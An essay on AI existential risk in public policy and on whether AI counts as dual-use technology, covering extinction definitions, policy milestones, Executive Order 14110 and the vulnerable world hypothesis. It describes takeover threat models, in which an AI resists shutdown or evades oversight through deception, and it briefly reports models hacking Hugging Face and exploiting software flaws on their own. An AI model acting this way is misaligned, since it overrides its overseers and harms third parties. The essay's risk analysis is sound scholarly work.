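# Existential Risk from AI in Public Policy and the Bearing of Dual-Use Technology

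## What existential risk from AI means and how it reached policy

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. For most of its history, the idea was discussed mainly by philosophers and a small circle of technologists. In 2023 it moved quickly into politics. Hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement about extinction, the president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament, and the British government convened an international summit on the most capable AI systems. People who take the danger seriously want governments to act before any disaster, for instance by testing powerful models or slowing their development. Their opponents consider the idea too speculative to guide law, and many add that it draws attention away from harm AI already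 does. AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that its capabilities serve both helpful and harmful ends, and all sides of the dispute use that fact in their arguments.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent bad rule

The standard meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. An "endurable" danger may do great damage, but its victims can recover or cope. A "terminal" one kills them or cripples their lives for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. If the worst happened, intelligent life from Earth would either die out or suffer a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

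*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later specified the potential as one for "desirable future development" and listed four ways to lose it. Humanity could die out early, survive but stagnate forever, reach advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. All four are defined relative to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

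Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, gave a shorter account in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is "locked into a terrible form". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two outcomes that people would survive. A disaster might damage the environment so badly that people live as foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might win global power and hold everyone in "a world in chains".

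These outcomes need different explanations. Extinction is easy to recognise. A collapse counts as existential only if civilisation never recovers, so anyone who predicts one must explain what would prevent rebuilding. One possible obstacle is that earlier generations have used up the easily mined coal, oil and metals. A permanent tyranny needs a way to defeat every future revolt, and Bostrom suggested advanced surveillance. Philosophers still argue over the details. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys whether to judge a catastrophe by what humanity actually loses or by what one should have expected at the time, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value (the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability).

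Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Read literally, his definition might not count the replacement of people by thinking machines as extinction, though most such outcomes would presumably still count as a ruined future. Politicians use "extinction" to mean the death of human beings, and the rest of the policy debate follows their usage.

AI could contribute to any of the three outcomes. Misuse is deliberate harm done with an AI system, such as a terrorist using one to design a virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In Bostrom's early illustration, the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The two risks can also overlap, as when a small group chooses the goals of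 the first superintelligence and rules the world with it. Policy proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot take them back.

### Where catastrophe ends and existential risk begins

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Researchers usually define the minimum harm by the number of deaths. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives the death of a tenth of the world's people as a typical threshold for a global catastrophe.

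An engineered disease that killed 10% of humanity would meet that threshold, with more than 800 million deaths at today's population. No war or plague on record has killed so many people. If farms, hospitals and governments recovered over the following decades, the event would be catastrophic but not existential. If a regime instead gained control of the whole world without killing anyone, used AI to monitor every conversation, and made itself impossible to overthrow, this would be an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because no later generation could choose another way of living.

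Whether a tyranny counts as an existential disaster depends on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though extremely horrible, and put a stable, repressive world government among the existential disasters. This distinction is awkward for officials because no one living under a tyranny could establish that it will last forever. Deaths, however, can be counted, and laws that define the danger often use a number of deaths or a sum of damage.

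The plague is a hard case too, because it could turn out to be existential if it started a war or a slow breakdown that ended in permanent collapse. Cremer and Kemp argue that drawing a neat line between the two categories requires knowing which catastrophes would change humanity's long-run course, and that nobody understands societies well enough to say. Ord partly accounts for this with the idea of a risk factor, which may not end civilisation itself but makes its end more likely. War between great powers is one, and Ord told Fitch that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk.

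The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gave a reason to distinguish existential catastrophes from lesser ones, even though the line is hard to find. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. At today's population, the 99% war would kill more than eight billion people, and killing everybody would add some 80 million deaths. Parfit nevertheless held that the step from 99% to everybody is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it also ends a history that might have run for another billion years.

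Bostrom calculated that one billion people living on Earth at any time, for one billion years, would make 10^18 years of life, or roughly 10^16 lives of a century each. A policy that lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but its force depends on two assumptions that Bostrom states: that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who rejects either assumption can still fear extinction, but won't get a number large enough to outweigh every other public goal.

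Critics still object that the outcomes are vague. In September 2026, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) took up the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asked what could possibly be similarly bad. Ord's collapse and dystopia are an answer to that. Benthall's other objection, that the hazard is poorly defined, is harder to answer. It uses a formula common in the study of disasters, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. The exposure is clear enough, at most every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But the hazard is given only as "AI", which covers too many things for anyone to tell from it what might go wrong.

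### Sudden and gradual routes

Most accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe describe a single event, in which an AI system far more capable than people pursues a badly specified goal and overpowers them. These accounts are supported by the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In Bostrom's best-known illustration of these claims, a machine with the goal of making paperclips kills people because they might turn it off, or because their bodies are raw material.

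The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis is modeled on climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total may.

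Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public argument nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation survives all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

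Almost every element of the scenario already exists in a milder form. People who speak of AI's present harms usually mean surveillance, disinformation and discrimination, and many participants in the debate treat these as separate from existential harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, told CNN that year that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of biased AI systems, were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, this separation is mistaken, because a regulator who curbs mass surveillance or online manipulation also makes an irreversible collapse less likely, to some unknown degree.

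Ord's risk factors, which include mass unemployment caused by AI, are close to the same idea. But Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and would describe the unemployment as making humanity less able to deal with such an event.

One objection to the gradual route is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This only partly answers the objection. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can spread everywhere within months, but poor evidence that the damage lasts, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. The accumulative hypothesis requires irreversible damage, and the 2040 story gives little explanation of why the damage would be permanent. A further objection is that nobody could track so many interacting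 disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that researchers should build simulations and systems for spotting dangerous thresholds, but most of that work has yet to be done.

The hypothesis also lacks a test for telling which social harms have existential implications, though Kasirzadeh grants that not all do. Without such a test, nearly any complaint about AI can be described as contributing to existential risk, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to do first.

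### Whose potential?

Bostrom and Ord both define the loss by what humanity could have become, which people disagree about. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote their critique, trace the standard definitions to what they call a techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the belief that there is value in forms of life beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, the belief that people should maximise the sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the belief that effects on the very distant future should take priority in at least some decisions. Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave of research in similar terms in their history, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

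Cremer and Kemp's strongest example is a world in which people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme counts this as permanent stagnation, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Few people would agree. Cremer and Kemp think the outlook behind the scheme is rare, and cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers sided with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that a view's popularity among philosophers is little evidence of whether it is true, but they object to a small and unrepresentative group defining the danger for everyone.

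Ord tried to avoid the difficulty by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then take its time deciding what future it wants, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because nobody can say which dangers threaten our potential before deciding what that potential is. For example, transhumanists see slower technological progress as a threat, while others see it as a source of safety. Cremer and Kemp think this problem affects Ord's advice on AI. He rates AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, yet recommends research into making general AI safe. They expected him to at least discuss delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

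Still, they concede that most people would want to avoid extinction, and this is the best reply to them. A government can want its citizens to stay alive without taking a position on posthuman futures. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, whatever one thinks of people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism. They add that the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

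So the policy case can rest on extinction alone, but it then excludes permanent tyranny and the 10^16 future lives. One could still argue for preventing tyranny on ordinary political grounds. Without the future lives, the probability of extinction has to be high enough to matter for the sake of people now alive and their near descendants. Published estimates also need care, because they may cover more than extinction. Ord's well-known figure of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe includes collapse and dystopia, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly present it as the chance of extinction.

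### From philosophy to policy

A danger becomes a policy category when governments start to organise work around it. The category then determines who is responsible, what evidence counts and which measures are considered. If a company's hiring software discriminates against women, an equality or labour regulator takes the case, examines the software's past decisions, and may fine the company. If a government regards AI as a possible cause of extinction, it gives the work to security officials and specialist testing bodies, who have no past cases to examine. Ord told Fitch that societies learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe allows no second try. The evidence therefore consists of laboratory tests, expert judgement and reasoning about systems that may not exist yet. The measures considered also shift towards licences, limits on who may obtain a model,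 or an agreed halt to development.

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses call for different kinds of governance. Preventing a sudden takeover would require central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. Preventing gradual erosion would require many bodies that each monitor their own sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for strain building up across the banking system. Kasirzadeh recommends that governments do both.

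People worried about intelligent machines long before any existed. The novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity in 1863, and the mathematician Alan Turing warned in the early 1950s that they might take control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the worry systematically and brought it to a large audience in the technology industry. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, existential risk had appeared in a report of the UN Secretary-General, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had referred to Ord's work, and a think tank was presenting the field's proposals to the British government. AI was one of several risks under discussion, along with pandemics and nuclear war.

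Existential risk moved up the policy agenda after ChatGPT's release. Four months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if companies would not stop. It warned of propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

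The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, followed with the *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The statement's single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It proposed no measures, which must have made it easier to sign, but it placed AI among dangers for which governments already had agencies, treaties and budgets.

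In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. She said AI has both civilian and military uses, and proposed an international panel of experts on it, modelled on the one that assesses climate science.

The first international summit on AI safety met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. A photograph from the second day, in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), shows von der Leyen, the US vice president Kamala Harris and the UN Secretary-General António Guterres with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. That phrase covers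 both misuse and loss of control. The declaration does not use the word "existential", and governments could agree to the weaker term "catastrophic" without taking a view on humanity's potential.

The stronger claim returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Brussels Times, *They're 'playing with our lives'*, 2026). Within days the heads of both companies called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted. The science writer Philip Ball dismissed the debate in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of where AI is going.

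## What dual-use means and whether AI fits the term

In arms control, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses, and von der Leyen relied on this meaning when she told the European Parliament that AI has both. Biologists and ethicists later gave the term a moral meaning, for research that can do good or harm. In 2023 a US executive order applied it to large AI models and counted escape from human control among the dangers. An AI system can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, so a conclusion based on one may not hold for another.

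### Civilian and military use

In arms control, a dual-use technology is one intended for civilian purposes that can also serve military ones. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report, gives this definition before turning to biology. Governments apply the definition through export controls, which require sellers to get permission before sending listed goods abroad. The term can cover ordinary products such as the PlayStation 2, a games console that officials once treated as dual-use because it could process high-quality images at high speed, as missile guidance systems do.

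AI fits this meaning easily. *The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey (2024) wrote at OpenAI, considers foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Hickey focuses mostly on what rival governments can see from outside. The same computers can run climate models or simulate a war. Converting a civilian capability to military use takes further research, testing and fitting it to weapons. When little of this work is needed, a state that adopts AI for peaceful reasons has trouble proving it, and its rivals may prepare for the worst.

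### Beneficial and harmful use

The best-known dual-use case in the life sciences began as pest control. Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and scientists there tried to make an infectious contraceptive for them. They added the gene for interleukin-4, a protein that helps regulate the immune system, to a mild mousepox virus. In 2001 they reported that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice and mice with natural resistance. The method was in standard textbooks, and the same change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

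Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, use the case to explain what they call the dual-use dilemma, in which the same research can be used for harm as well as good. They distinguish the original researchers, who typically intend only good, from secondary users, who use the results for another purpose. The researchers face a dilemma because of what secondary users might do.

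The Fink report had already listed seven "experiments of concern", including ones that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or help it escape detection. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how the report helped shift concern from technologies and materials, which export controls can cover, to research itself.

Harmful use and military use only partly overlap. Miller and Selgelid imagine a drug supplier who releases a pathogen to sell the cure, a civilian use that is plainly harmful. Military research may serve a good purpose, as when an army studies how a germ spreads through the air so that it can protect people from an enemy's attack. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction. It bans biological weapons but allows work on dangerous agents for protective purposes, including military ones, although defence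 often requires the same knowledge as making a weapon.

None of this establishes how much potential for harm makes research dual-use. Resnik (2008), in *What is “Dual Use” Research?*, complained that Miller and Selgelid had left their main term undefined. A definition limited to dangerous microbes would miss a mathematical model of how terrorists could poison the US milk supply, which a leading journal published in 2005 over the objections of federal health officials. A very broad definition would burden harmless science with too much paperwork. Resnik asked whether the chance of harm had to be 5% or 10%, and whether a threat meant one death, a hundred deaths or a million dollars in losses.

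Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, proposes that an item, which may be knowledge, a technology or a physical object, is dual-use if its intended purpose is not weapons but there is a high enough risk that someone could use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone could use it in an improvised one. A threat exists only where some group intends to carry it out, so the same item can be dual-use in one place and not in another. Forge gives the example of scissors, which are dual-use between the airport security screen and the baggage claim. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that bomb-makers also use, and Australia regulates its supply for that reason.

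Forge's definition sets no numerical thresholds, and Resnik could fairly object to that. It also covers only weapons, so it would exclude AI-written fraud unless "weapon" were read very loosely. Its most useful feature for AI policy is that it excludes things with no good use to weigh against the bad one. Forge therefore does not count sarin gas or the nuclear waste in a dirty bomb as dual-use, though both need careful guarding.

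### The order's "dual-use foundation model"

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that met several conditions at once. The model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

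The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. It might also permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one trained not to discuss nerve agents would still qualify if it had the underlying ability.

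The first two dangers fit the life-science meaning well. Chemistry that helps one person design a medicine may help another design a poison, and knowing where a program is weak helps both defenders and attackers. Evasion of control does not fit, because when a model deceives its supervisors, nobody gains a benefit that a wrongdoer could divert. The deception is a fault in the model, and under Forge's exclusion a fault with only bad effects raises no dual-use question. Miller and Selgelid's dilemma also depends on a secondary user with bad intentions, whereas a model could escape control even when its developer and all its users mean well.

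One defence of the order is that it applied the label to models, which plainly have good uses, and only listed evasion among the things that make some of them dangerous. That reading is fair, but it reduces "dual-use" to "useful and dangerous", which would also describe the car with bad brakes. A better defence is that the ability to deceive has good uses, even though a tendency to deceive one's own supervisors does not. Companies hire security testers to break in without being noticed, and a model that can disguise its actions could help with that work. The order's wording could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from regulators, which would be ordinary misuse, but it more naturally refers to control of the model itself.

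The order therefore stretched the term and put misuse and loss of control in one category. This was practical in one respect, since the same developers can test for both before they release a model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) finds the same grouping in safety research. Work on frontier models examines whether they can evade control and whether they will explain how to make a bomb, without reference to any particular application. Traditional safety engineers instead assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. But risks that can be tested for together may still need different remedies. Checking customers' identities may keep a model away from terrorists, but it does nothing about a model that deceives honest customers.

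President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its successor of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify. People still interpret the new category in terms of dual use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describes it as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools.

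### If almost everything is dual-use

The molecular biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the Fink report quotes, observed in 2000 that people had turned every major technology to hostile ends, from metallurgy and explosives to aviation and electronics. If that is right, an official learns very little from hearing AI called dual-use. Forge similarly argues that if a merely possible bad use were enough to make something dual-use, the category would be too large to manage. There is some evidence for this worry in biology, where Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, judged a decade after the Fink report that the term had not clearly identified which research needed extra scrutiny.

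Defenders of the term usually narrow it by severity. For Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, a dual-use problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether a scientist may go ahead. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, American biosecurity advisers likewise reserve "dual-use research of concern" for work that would be especially harmful if misapplied. The executive order's phrase "serious risk" also sets a severity threshold. Such a threshold excludes trivial cases, but it works better for classifying uses than for classifying general-purpose models, because the same model may both draft a wedding speech and explain how to culture a pathogen.

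Another way to narrow the category is to include only technologies that are easy to convert from one use to the other. Forge describes a technique for turning bacteria into a fine spray against gypsy moths. It works equally well on anthrax because the two bacteria are very similar, so someone who already has the sprayer needs only a different input. A car factory can also contribute to a war, but someone has to refit it first. Nearly all foundation models pass this test. Hickey argues that their generality makes them easy to convert, so the test distinguishes AI from car factories but not one large model from another.

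Uplift is more promising. It is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than with other available means. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives a would-be poisoner very little uplift, but one that guides a novice through the laboratory step where novices usually fail may give a great deal. Uplift is close to what the order meant by lowering the barrier for non-experts, and researchers can measure it by comparing people who are given the model with people who have only the internet.

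The uplift test still has two problems. The baseline shifts because each widely available model becomes one of the "other means" against which the next is judged. A long series of models could therefore add a lot of uplift together, even though each added too little to look dangerous. And while uplift is the best test for the order's first two examples, it cannot be applied to the third, a model that evades control on its own, because there is no person whose abilities the model raises.

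### Whether safety is a property of a model

All these tests assume that someone can examine a model and judge how dangerous it is. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a closely related assumption. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts outside the model, and that a person with bad intentions can withhold those facts from it.

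Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached. That text is harmless by itself, and the model isn't given the attachment, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

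Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Disinformation is even harder for a model to avoid assisting, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. They cite research that found the misleading stories 50 times as effective at increasing vaccine hesitancy. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attacks arrive. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

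Its authors acknowledge limits to the argument. It mainly concerns misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and a model should refuse to produce them. They also grant that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious accounts, which is easier than judging one request at a time because an analyst can review hundreds of queries. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on a stranger's computer.

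*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their argument but objects to the blanket rule. Some safety measures make sense in the model, others in the surrounding system, and choosing between them takes judgement. A further objection is that even if a model's safety depends on context, its abilities depend on context much less. If a model cannot find a flaw in a program with every tool and hint available, it cannot do so for a criminal either. Executive Order 14110 relied only on this weaker claim about abilities, because it classified models by what they could do, regardless of their safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to certifying a model as safe than to identifying one as dangerous.

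Later practice has borrowed from both sides. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that the company would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. The decision began with a measurement of the model, but vetting users supplies some of the context that a model lacks, in keeping with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

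They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* noted that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited such flaws on its own. Claude Mythos Preview is not an open model, so this does not strictly contradict them, but their low estimate is no longer a reliable guide to how much risk AI adds. Their advice on testing has held up better. They wanted testers to stop asking whether a model could be misused, since the answer is always yes, and to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do.

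Accidents are harder for them to account for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No criminal was withholding context. The models' own behaviour mattered, as did the setting, since a model with no outside connection could not have broken into another company.

### Three cases

A tool that finds flaws in software is dual-use in the arms-control sense, because a hospital can use it to repair its systems and an army can use it to enter an enemy's. Switching between these uses takes almost no work, since both need the same list of flaws. The tool also fits the life-science meaning, because whether it helps or harms depends on what people do after the search, when one person writes a repair and another writes an attack. Signatories of an open letter in August 2026 said that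 AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses and that attacks would become more numerous and more complicated.

Whether the tool met the order's definition would depend on how it was built. A large general model that finds and exploits flaws in many kinds of target matches the second example almost exactly. A fuzzer, a simple program that feeds random input to software until something breaks, also finds flaws, but it falls outside the definition because it has no training data or parameters.

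A protein-design model is a more worrying example of the same gap. It proposes new proteins with chosen properties, such as one that blocks a virus. Someone might also use it to look for a toxin, which makes it dual-use in the life-science sense, at least in principle. Forge would also require a real risk that some group could turn a design on a screen into a weapon. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, the hard parts of a biological attack include obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result.

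The arms-control meaning adds little here. Because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids the weapons themselves, a lawful military use would be protective, such as a treatment for soldiers, and would look much like the civilian one. The order's definition probably wouldn't cover a model trained only on proteins, because such a model has not learned from broad data, does not work across a wide range of contexts, and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The definition could therefore include a general chatbot but exclude a specialised tool with a direct bearing on biological weapons.

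The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are knowledge, distinct from the models used to find them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat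 to the public’*).

This discovery is dual-use in the arms-control sense, since banks and armies both rely on cryptography and an intelligence agency could use a weakness to read a rival's messages. It also closely matches Miller and Selgelid's dilemma. The companies say they test for such weaknesses so that defenders have time to act, but a secondary user could use the same result to attack. The order's term covers models, so it would not apply to the discovery itself. It might well have applied to the unreleased models, if they were large enough and a weakness in mathematics counts as a "vulnerability".

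Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people come to trust a cipher when it survives them. Anthropic did so in July 2026, when it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its next generation of algorithms. Anthropic also published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which Johnson describes as too slight to justify abandoning the algorithms. The withheld findings were different because they concerned algorithms already protecting people, and they seemed serious enough for the NSA to urge operators of the most sensitive US networks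 to replace those algorithms faster. This difference fits well with Forge's view that dual-use depends on time and place.

Withholding the method made sense because defenders need less information than attackers. A bank can move to the new standards, which rest on different mathematics, without knowing how the old ones fail. But the silence also left people guessing, and Johnson describes a week of speculation that the financial system was days or weeks from exposure. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used methods, was affected.

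Secrecy also lasts only until someone else makes the discovery. Two companies had already reached their findings separately, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Even a fast switch to new algorithms cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

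## The argument that wide access could lead to existential catastrophe

Once a dangerous discovery stops being secret, the danger depends on how many people can use it and what they want. Many people who call AI an existential risk start from this point. They argue that AI will give large numbers of people destructive abilities that only governments or trained specialists once had, that some of these people will use them, that defences will not improve fast enough to stop every attack, and that the harm from one attack, or from many together, could be existential. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states the first of these four premises when it warns that AI could help terrorists carry out attacks "previously limited to nation-states". The argument depends on all four, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

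### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the argument does not depend on AI. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

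In this imagined history, nobody manages to contain the discovery. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the knowledge further. If the government bans nuclear physics, students shut out of the field wonder why, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. Officials can confiscate glass and batteries, but enforcing the ban takes informants, police raids and constant surveillance, and many cities are destroyed anyway. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down entirely, and the collapse might be permanent because somebody rediscovers the bomb whenever civilisation starts to recover.

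Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

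A technology can be dangerous in this way because it is extremely easy to use or because a single use does extreme harm. Bostrom considers a nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive its invention. But if the same group could instead make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

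The vulnerable world hypothesis is weaker than people sometimes assume. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people, a loss from which humanity could recover. Bostrom describes a separate, existential version of the hypothesis but sets it aside because he thinks devastation would already be bad enough to justify drastic measures. So even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the fourth premise needs its own argument.

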